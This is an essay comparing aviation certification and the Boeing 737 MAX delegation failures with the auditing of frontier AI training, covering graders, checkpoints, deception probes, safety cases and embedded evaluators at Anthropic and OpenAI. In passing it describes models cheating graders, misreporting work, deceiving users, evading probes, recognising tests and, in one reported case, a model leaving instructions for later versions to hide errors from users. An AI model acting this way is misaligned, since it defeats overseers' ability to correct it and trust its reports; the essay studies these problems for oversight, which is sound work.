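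This emphasis is right for frontier models too. A reviewer can learn a lot about what a conventional program will do from a sound design and correct code, but much less about what a model will do from well-kept data and a tidy training log. Neither EASA nor the industry committee has settled on a method for machine learning at the top two levels, so a company that claims to follow aviation practice for a model whose failure could be catastrophic is claiming to follow a practice that doesn't yet exist.

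### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Another approach is to state what any evidence must prove and let the applicant propose how to prove it. A working group that included NASA and the FAA reduced what must be proved to three "overarching properties", which Luettig and colleagues applied to their lamp-recognition system. The properties are defined without reference to code or low-level requirements. The table compares the lamp system with a general-purpose model that employees use as a programming agent.

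| Property | What the applicant must show | Lamp recogniser | Programming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the behaviour is correct and complete, judged by what people actually want | Identify the colour of a known lamp and reject anything else | Do any programming task a user sets, stay within permissions and report honestly |
| Correctness | The system behaves as described in all foreseeable conditions | Laboratory measurements of known lamps give the right answers | Many tasks have no single right answer, and users can type anything |
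| Innocuity | Anything in the system that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable effect | The system can only give a label or a rejection | The model has many abilities nobody asked for, including some that would help it break into networks |

The applicant breaks each property into smaller claims until a test result, measurement or document directly supports each one. Luettig and colleagues found that this helped them identify several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, in the machine learning they used. They also applied EASA's process and met its main objectives, but many of its other objectives did not fit a system with no human user.

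The properties are worth examining in a general-purpose model, though nobody can establish them in full. Intent is hard to establish because there is no complete description of what people want, and correctness because nobody can list the foreseeable conditions or judge every output. Innocuity is the hardest. In conventional software, developers establish it mostly by using coverage analysis to find surplus code, then deleting that code. A model's surplus abilities are harder to remove because they share weights with the ones people want, and finding a security flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

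Auditors can make progress by examining a narrower claim than that the agent is harmless. For example, the company could show that, when 500 employees use this version with a fixed set of tools and permissions, no session can reach a system outside an approved list. Ordinary software limits the possible actions, even though the possible inputs are still unlimited. The properties then apply fairly well to that software, but not to harm done through permitted actions, such as a subtle flaw in code that an employee accepts.

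Aviation is adopting language models for particular jobs. The agenda of an EASA event in August 2025 included a Lufthansa Group project on a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model. Troubleshooting has a bounded subject and trained users, so someone can write down most of what the assistant should and shouldn't do. An authority could likewise approve a general model one configuration and one use at a time. It would need other evidence for risks that depend on the model itself, such as theft of its weights or deliberate deception.

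### Behaviour specifications and training records

A frontier model's closest equivalent to requirements is a written description of how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Auditors can check whether each rule is verifiable, as high-level requirements must be under DO-178C, by having people apply it independently. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 replies against the rule "do not overstate what you have done", and each finds that 80 comply. They would agree on about 68 replies by chance, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 80, that is only 12 more than chance, out of a possible 32, and the rule is too vague to audit.

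When reviewers agree and the model complies, the auditors know that the model follows a meaningful rule in the situations they tried. The rule may still be bad, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where software correctly implemented a bad requirement. A company can also write its rules after seeing what the model does. Conflicts between rules are harder to test, because a hundred rules form 4,950 pairs and testing each rule alone doesn't show which one the model will follow when two clash.

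Data and training records are the nearest substitute for the links between requirements and code. EASA wants an engineer to be able to trace any version of a model back through its training to the raw data. For data from outside sources, the applicant can treat a later point as the origin if it explains how it handled the data up to then. For text from the web, that point could be the day the company downloaded it.

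Auditors can check that digital fingerprints of the data files match the log and search the files for questions from the company's own evaluations. They can also replay part of the run by repeating a few hundred steps from a saved checkpoint, using the recorded data and settings, and comparing the result with the company's record. Parallel hardware produces small numerical differences, so the plan should set a tolerance beforehand. A successful replay is strong evidence that the records for those steps are genuine, which an auditor can't establish by reading them.

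But accurate records do not show what the model learned, and they may not even show that the data are bad. If someone has planted 250 malicious documents among a billion, a random sample of 149 has less than a one in 20,000 chance of containing any. Auditors also cannot apply EASA's main test, whether the data are representative, unless someone has defined the domain the data should represent. Records are most useful when something has already gone wrong and investigators need to find the cause.

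### What training rewarded

The rewards in reinforcement learning are closer to real requirements than the published specification is, because the model adapts to them. Many graders are ordinary programs, so auditors can apply aviation's methods to them directly. Suppose a grader rewards a programming attempt when (A or B) and C, where A means the program passes its tests, B means a reviewing model approves it, and C means the agent has left protected files alone. This condition has the same logic as the altitude warning, so the same four tests check it. A hurried team is most likely to skip Test 4, in which the program passes but the agent has changed a protected file.

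Another useful idea in EASA's paper is that the team must report some requirements that emerge during development to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, namely those it cannot trace to a higher-level requirement. A new grader is a requirement of this kind. For example, a reward for finishing tasks quickly may encourage the model to skip permission checks, so the company's safety staff should hear about it before training resumes. An auditor can check whether they were told in time.

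A grader that passes these checks gives the intended rewards, but those rewards may not teach the model the intended behaviour. Suppose 1% of attempts cheat in a way that always earns the reward, while honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 cheat and 198 succeed honestly, so cheating makes up almost 5% of the rewarded attempts. Training then reinforces whatever was rewarded, so cheating's share grows. This can happen even if the grader's code has no errors, because the fault lies in what A, B and C fail to measure. Reading the rewarded attempts is therefore at least as important as reading the grader.

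When a grader is itself a model, like the reviewer in condition B, an auditor can read its instructions and test it on planted examples, but cannot trace its judgements any better than those of the model in training.

### Comparing checkpoints

Companies save checkpoints anyway, so auditors can run the same tests on two of them and see what changed in between. If a model misreports its work in 40 out of 10,000 tasks before a month of reinforcement learning and in 70 afterwards, the increase of 30 is probably real, because the expected random variation in that difference is about √(40 + 70), or 10.5. The auditors can then look at what the company rewarded that month, or test the checkpoints in between to narrow down when the increase happened.

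Detecting a change in rare behaviour requires a large test. With 1,000 tasks and the same rates, the counts would be 4 and 7, and the difference of 3 would be smaller than the expected variation of 3.3. A finding of "no change" from such a test would be very weak evidence that the rate had stayed the same.

Comparison also can't replace aviation's impact analysis, which often lets engineers repeat only some of the tests after a change. A training step can adjust every weight, so any part of the model's behaviour could change. Even a small update therefore needs a broad set of tests.

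Comparing two checkpoints can miss a fault they share. The later checkpoint may also seem better behaved only because it is better at recognising tests. The company decides which checkpoints to keep, so the plan should set the saving schedule before training starts.

The same method applies to the final conversion of the model. Companies often store weights with fewer digits in the version they serve, to make it cheaper to run. EASA requires applicants to document such transformations and show that they have not degraded the model. An AI auditor can check for degradation by giving both versions the same inputs, paying particular attention to refusals and other safety behaviour, since a small change in average accuracy can hide a larger change in that behaviour.

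### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour. If it succeeded completely, it would restore something like traceability. So far, researchers can sometimes start from a behaviour and find internal activity that contributes to it, but they can't go through all the weights and state what each is for. They therefore can't show that the network contains nothing else, which innocuity requires.

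EASA asks for explanations suited to their audience. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need details of how the model works internally, while a pilot needs to understand a particular output in time to act on it. For vision systems, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that influenced the result. Where full insight isn't possible, regulators expect additional safety measures for the remaining risk. That rule is sensible for frontier models, because full insight into them is currently impossible.

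One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether the model is being deceptive, from the network's internal activity. Auditors can test a probe on planted examples. They can also ask the researchers to suppress the activity it detects and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, the probe has found something that affects the behaviour, not just a pattern that accompanies it.

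Suppose a model deceives its user in one session out of 1,000, and a probe flags 95% of the deceptive sessions and 1% of the honest ones. In 100,000 sessions, it flags 95 deceptive sessions and 999 honest ones. More than nine out of ten alerts are false, but the probe is still a good tool for choosing what to inspect, because auditors now have about 1,100 sessions to read instead of 100,000.

The deception probe's 95% result is a poor basis for approval because it comes from examples of deception that researchers knew how to produce, and the probe may miss other kinds. If a company trains its model to satisfy the probe, the model may learn to deceive in a way that the probe does not detect. The model's written reasoning is much easier to read, but it has a similar weakness because it can leave out what determined the answer.

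### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence into one argument, and OpenAI now uses such cases for training. Auditors can check each claim against its evidence, look for missing steps and try to construct objections that would defeat the argument. If the case survives these checks, its conclusion follows from its evidence and assumptions but is only as reliable as they are.

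Breaking a general worry into testable claims is hard. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reviews a method by Schnitzer and colleagues that attaches a measurement to each claim and sets the stage of development at which the evidence should exist. They tried it on a driverless regional train, covering inaccurate labels, differences between synthetic and real data, and lack of robustness. Several concerns had no generally accepted measurement, so parts of the argument relied on expert judgement. A similar argument for a general-purpose model will need far more judgement, because its uses are less constrained than those of a train, which follows a track and a timetable and has a short list of things it must not hit.

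Doubt also accumulates over a long argument. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and the auditors are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Reviewers who approve the claims one by one can easily miss this.

In practice the claims are rarely independent. The test results, the comparison of checkpoints and the rewards in training may all depend on the same automatic grader. An error in the grader would then undermine all three, even though they appear to corroborate each other. Auditors should ask how much of the case would remain without each piece of evidence, and spend their time testing for themselves any piece that most of the case depends on.

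## Delegating compliance findings without losing control of them

An authority rarely has enough specialists to check all this evidence alone. For more than 50 years, the FAA has let qualified people in industry make many compliance findings on its behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, led investigators to ask whether the FAA had delegated too much. An AI authority would face a similar choice about how much to delegate, because many of the people who can test a frontier model work for the company that made it or depend on that company for contracts.

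### Who can sign for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate the examinations, tests and inspections behind a certificate to qualified private persons, called designees. The FAA keeps its power over these matters, because it can withdraw the delegation at any time and anyone affected by a designee's decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it.

Some designees are individual engineers with authority in one field, such as engines or flight controls. They may be consultants or the applicant's own employees. Since 2005, the FAA has also been able to authorise a whole company under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The company then runs a unit of employees who make findings for the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that this programme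 gave manufacturers more authority than they had before. The programme also changed what the FAA supervises, from particular engineers to a company's system for managing them.

A designee can approve a document, which makes the finding without an FAA engineer having to look at it, or only recommend approval, which leaves the finding to the FAA. Recommendations take more of the FAA's time, but the FAA gets a specialist's signed opinion and keeps the final say. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that Boeing's manual ruled out recommendations for flight-test reports whose approval the FAA had kept for itself, so Boeing submitted the data without them. Designees at other companies did sign recommendations, and the reviewers wanted Boeing's to do the same.

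The FAA decides which airworthiness rules apply to a design, whether to grant exemptions and whether to issue the certificate. It also chooses which compliance findings to retain on each project, and can delegate more of them as the work goes on.

A dedicated FAA office supervised Boeing's unit. The office's engineers made the compliance findings the FAA had not delegated, audited the unit on site and from their desks, interviewed its members and required corrective action when they found problems. If a unit performs badly, the FAA can take back some of its work without closing the unit. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it waited until September 2025 to return part of that job.

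Europe divides the work in a similar way but on a different legal basis. EASA approves a company as a design organisation once the company shows that it can control its own design work. The company must have staff who check each demonstration of compliance independently of the engineers who produced it. It then declares, on its own responsibility, that the design complies, and EASA chooses which demonstrations to verify. The company can approve minor changes without asking EASA.

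Under the European system, employees avoid the awkward position of representing the regulator against their own employer, but the people who check compliance then answer only to the company. The crashes do not show which system is better, because EASA also approved the 737 MAX, relying heavily on the FAA's work.

### How MCAS changed

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. The MAX, a much later version, had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS acts when a sensor gives a high reading for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

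Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the company extended MCAS to low speeds, where it let the system move the stabiliser further. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, it did so four times.

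The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what Boeing's designees knew and whether they told the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command, and found the result "catastrophic" | Four designees knew of this result; the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
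| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training; a designee agreed | The committee found no evidence that the designee told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger low-speed version; within hours, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign until after the first crash |
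| 2016 | A designee questioned how pilots would cope with repeated commands and how false sensor readings would affect MCAS | The designee did not pass these concerns on |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivered aircraft on which the alert for disagreeing sensors did not work | One designee knew and did not tell the FAA |

Some FAA staff may have heard about MCAS in briefings, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that they could not have learned from the certification documents which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing had spread the description over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and had not updated the certification plans to include MCAS's operation at low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, without the assumptions behind it. The summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorise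 official flight tests, too late to influence the design.

In most of these cases the designees had not broken a rule. The committee's staff found that no rule required them to pass on what they knew. A designee could judge correctly that a document met the regulations, sign it and keep quiet about a serious doubt.

### What the FAA had delegated

The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later delegated more. So for many parts of the aircraft, Boeing employees accepted Boeing's plans on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no sign that this was common at other companies, although it did not check them all. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too.

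An FAA office of 45 people supervised Boeing's unit of about 1,500. Twenty-four of the 45 were engineers, and some of them may have been new to the work. Each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes had two technical staff from the FAA. If each of the 24 engineers worked 220 days a year and spent half of that time on supervision, they would have had less than two days a year for each member of the unit. The other half of their time had to cover every finding the FAA retained.

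Under those conditions, delegating a finding is an easy way to clear a backlog. The reviewers recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that it would not have to delegate findings for lack of staff. They also wrote that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays involved.

Designees at Boeing also worked under pressure. In a November 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Some people may have been too worried to answer. The survey does not show how many findings the pressure changed, but even a modest effect would matter in such a large unit.

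Boeing's rules also made it hard for designees to take a problem to the FAA. Designees had to try to settle it inside the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. A designee who feared reprisals would be unlikely to contact the FAA this way.

The FAA knew about problems of this kind before it certified the aircraft. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the two people in charge of its unit would not advocate for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had made over $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations occurred. The initial payment was about 0.015%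 of that profit, which gave Boeing little reason to risk delaying an aircraft.

### Which faults came from delegation

Several causes of the crashes had nothing to do with who signed the documents. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the aircraft's safety issues. Both were faults in Boeing's requirements for the software.

Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS covered Revision C of the software requirements, which included only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis after Revision C. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the analysis. It also assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft's trim after each unwanted command, so several commands would be no worse than one.

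Boeing also made the mistake of analysing only the worst case. It had studied what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor failed and the other gave false readings. It had already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. But a less severe failure can be more dangerous if it is far more likely.

Suppose each sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, an illustrative figure. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵), which satisfies aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours. If the failure of one particular sensor can bring the aircraft down, the rate is one in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times the limit. The design would then be acceptable only if pilots recovered at least 9,999 times out of 10,000. Boeing relied on pilots to recover, although its own test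 pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and federal guidance assumed a response within four.

If FAA engineers had made every finding themselves from the same documents, they would still have read a safety analysis of the milder version. The rules for modified aircraft added to the problem by letting Boeing assess the changed parts and the areas they affected without examining every interaction across the aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even a completely independent designee could have confirmed that Boeing complied with an inadequate process.

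Delegation still mattered, because it removed a chance to catch the mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that belief, but it is plausible, because Boeing's designees had asked the right questions. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. People in the unit could see the danger, but their doubts did not reach anyone with both the independence and the power to demand a change.

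Keeping a finding inside the FAA would not have guaranteed a better answer either. The committee's staff describe FAA managers overruling their specialists in Boeing's favour on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the 737 MAX. So an authority has to protect its own engineers as well as its designees.

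### The 2020 act and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature of an airliner, it must now review the applicant's assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their aircraft to the FAA. The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and provide advisers whom members can consult. The act also penalises interference with members' work. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the FAA can now impose larger civil penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on members.

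These remedies address most of the failures on the 737 MAX, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Two months after the act passed, DOT OIG reported that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough. It acknowledged the FAA's steps against undue pressure, but doubted that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in the unit. Because the act had barely taken effect, the report is better treated as a baseline for judging later progress.

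Later accounts suggest that the pressure continued. In a report based on whistleblowers' accounts, the Senate Commerce Committee said that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure at Boeing. It also described an engineer who had to test engines for the FAA while preparing the same engines to pass. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but warned that they could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs.

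DOT OIG had made 14 recommendations, and in June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, it still listed two of them as open. One of the two is that the FAA update its rule on modified aircraft to deal with new technology. The other 12 are closed, which shows that the FAA took the actions it had agreed to but doesn't show whether designees feel freer to speak. A repeat of the 2016 survey, run by someone other than Boeing, would be better evidence on that question.

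The largest penalty was for deceiving the regulator. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) records that Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation. That is large enough for a manufacturer to take seriously, but it came after the crashes had killed 346 people. A settlement over undue pressure on designees and related failures cost Boeing $1.21 million, according to the Fierce Electronics report.

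### What delegation needs in order to work

The 737 MAX case suggests four conditions for safe delegation. The authority must itself hold the power it delegates, and it must be competent enough to check how designees use that power. The company must not be able to punish designees for their findings, and the authority must learn everything relevant that designees know.

In most countries, no authority approves frontier models, so there is no approval power to delegate. An assessor can advise an AI company, but the company decides what to do with the advice, as in METR's 2026 pilot. The EU comes closer, because its AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Elsewhere, calling an assessor a designee would imply an authority they have not been given.

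To check its designees, an authority needs people who can repeat some of their work and notice when something is new. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the differences between the two versions were large enough that Boeing should have presented MCAS as new. An AI company could similarly describe an agent that runs for days as an update to its chatbot. Auditors who had only read the company's summary might accept this, but someone who had used both systems probably would not.

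Random checks can miss a single dangerous function such as MCAS, so the authority should also examine whatever is new or has changed most. When it delegates a finding it had planned to keep, it should record why, so that reviewers can see if the reason was a shortage of engineers.

Protecting designees may be harder in AI companies than in aviation. Many employees own shares, and a finding that delays a release could cost them a lot of money. An authority could bar designees from owning shares in the company, require that their pay be set outside the product teams, and require its own approval for any dismissal. External assessors have a similar problem if they depend on the company for their next contract. Working for an independent employer helps only if the company cannot quietly replace assessors who report unwelcome findings.

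Assessors should have to disclose their doubts as well as test results. Under a narrow contract, an assessor might confirm that a model passed its cybersecurity tests without mentioning that the model seemed to recognise them as tests. The authority should require assessors to report anything that could change its decision, even if nobody asked about it, and no confidentiality agreement should prevent this. Assessors also need a way to talk to the authority without the company receiving a summary of the conversation.

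Disclosure matters most after a change. If a company gives a programming agent new permissions, such as a connection to outside systems, an earlier finding may no longer apply, just as the safety analysis of the high-speed version of MCAS did not cover the system's later extension to low speeds.

For the hypothetical 190-day training run, an authority could divide the findings as follows.

| Finding | Who makes it | Reason |
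|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards and the provisional grade are adequate (day −20) | The authority | All later findings depend on them |
| The log of changes is accurate (day 67) | A designee approves | The work is routine, and the authority can repeat part of it |
| The containment holds (day 98) | A designee recommends; the authority decides | The test needs rare skills, and a mistake could harm outsiders |
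| The automatic grader catches planted violations (day 165) | A designee approves, using violations that the authority has written | The test has a clear pass mark |
| Employees may start using the model (day 169) | The authority | This is a judgement about acceptable risk |
| An earlier finding still holds after new tools or permissions | The authority, unless it delegates the finding again | The original evidence may no longer apply |

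The authority keeps the list of hazards because a mistake there can make all the later checks irrelevant, as it did at Boeing. Delegating the day-67 check is less risky, since the authority can reread the log and correct a bad finding while training continues.

### Public or private assessors

An authority could delegate work to the company's own staff, to private firms or to experts it appoints. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine existing audit regimes divide this work. The regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, online platforms, company accounts, financial products, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each regime, the paper records who develops the audit methods, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors.

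Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe or poorly understood, where claims were costly to verify and where auditors needed sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. Private auditors did more in large markets with well-understood risks. Radio devices, for instance, are too numerous for a public body to test each one, and a faulty device does relatively little harm.

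From this, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for deciding who should audit. The authority first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an independent public auditor. It then considers who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary skills, staff and access. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits both answers. Applying these steps to advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals or involve critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private firms could audit company governance, most security practices and ordinary model behaviour, under public oversight.

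The study describes how regimes divide the work but does not show which division produces the best audits. It states that it neither measured effectiveness directly nor established causes. Some of its measures are also rough, such as using the number of news search results to represent public concern. It counts aviation among the regimes with high public involvement, although the FAA had delegated some of the most important documents on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Comparing formal responsibilities can miss how much of the work the authority actually does.

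The case for private auditors also has a well-known counterexample in credit rating agencies. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), criticises proposals for government-licensed firms to certify AI developers, who would choose and pay the firm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst refused to give the top rating. The agencies had government approval too, but strictness would have lost them business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was years away and too small to threaten them.

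Letting a company choose its auditor can make a model that should fail more likely to pass, even if every audit firm is honest. Suppose each of three firms has an independent 20% chance of passing such a model by mistake. If the authority assigns one firm at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can get an informal opinion from all three before choosing, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

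Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from shopping around, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make private auditors improve. Auditors that receive the same amount of work however well they perform have little reason to invest in better tests. If companies choose their auditors instead, the auditors will compete to be fast, cheap and no stricter than the government's minimum.

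The usual reply is that a public body would lack the staff to do everything itself. Stein and colleagues estimate that public auditing of advanced AI in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of people, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, five developers with four serious threats each would need up to 240 auditors if all the work happened at once. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to set high standards alone. To limit conflicts of interest, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want a separate body to accredit auditors and remove those who perform badly.

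A shortage of public staff is a good reason to use private auditors, but not to let developers choose them. An authority could combine random assignment with competition by hiding known faults in some of the evidence and recording how many each audit firm finds. If one firm catches 90% of the faults and another catches 60%, the authority could give them work in a ratio of three to two, still deciding at random which audit goes to which firm. Developers would pay into a common fund so that no audit firm depended on a particular client. The authority would need far fewer staff to write the faults and check the results than to carry out every audit, but those staff would need enough skill to invent faults that a capable auditor might miss.

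## Setting the terms on which auditors work inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, examine unreleased models and internal records, and question some staff. These embedded assessors are the closest AI has come to aviation's inspections during development. But no regulator sent them, so what they can see, ask and publish depends on their agreement with the company.

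The Hugging Face attack in July strengthened the case for such access, because it happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can check these procedures by testing only the finished model. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access".

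### Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's four agreements

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that sort outside evaluators into tiers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts of what they write. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. Six people from METR have this access, which includes company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use.

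OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Only that run |
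| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on graded tasks | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the most detailed task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has already found a case of this kind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

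Apollo has to assess the fourth claim before it can say much about the third. If OpenAI's monitors cannot recognise the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record from internal use is weak evidence that no model attempted it.

### What the assessors can see

OpenAI's agreement gives Apollo most of the kinds of evidence that an audit of training needs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists code, datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including available reasoning and rewards. Apollo can also send its own prompts to intermediate checkpoints. It can therefore see what training rewarded and compare a model before and after training. These are two of the more informative checks available when there are no full requirements.

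This access is much narrower in range. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". The contract therefore gives Apollo no right to examine a different model from the same checkpoint, even if that model misbehaves.

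Anthropic defines METR's access by comparison with a role inside the company, so METR does not have to list in advance everything it might need. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. But UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, also relaying TechCrunch, describes the same three categories as information that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. In that case, assessors could still base a conclusion on evidence they had seen but could not publish.

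Anthropic's August risk report shows how much an assessor can learn from an internal document. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true of that figure, but most readers would have taken it to mean a factor well below two.

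On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report could not have made that judgement with much confidence.

### Which staff the assessors can question

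UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

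Suppose 200 people work on a training run and ten of them know about a serious problem. If the assessors choose 15 people to interview at random, they have about a 55% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 15, the chance could be zero, and the assessors would have no way of knowing. An open invitation for staff to speak to the assessors could work better than either method, because the ten can identify themselves and only one has to come forward.

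Few employees are likely to speak to the assessors if OpenAI must hear about it first. Boeing's designees faced a similar rule, which required them to give their unit a summary of any conversation with FAA engineers. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control some conversations, since an employee could accidentally reveal a customer's data or a security weakness. It could address that risk by briefing employees on what they must not disclose, without knowing who has spoken to the assessors.

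Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the team switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, if the agreement covers them, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

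This rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports. But when assessors ask OpenAI to confirm something that only a few people know, it can often work out who told them. Assessors should therefore look for a document first and ask for confirmation only when they can't find one.

Employees' written conversations can reveal more than interviews, because people write them without thinking of an auditor. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Full access would expose much private and irrelevant material. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors search only the channels of the teams working on the run under assessment.

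### Who sets the priorities and who pays
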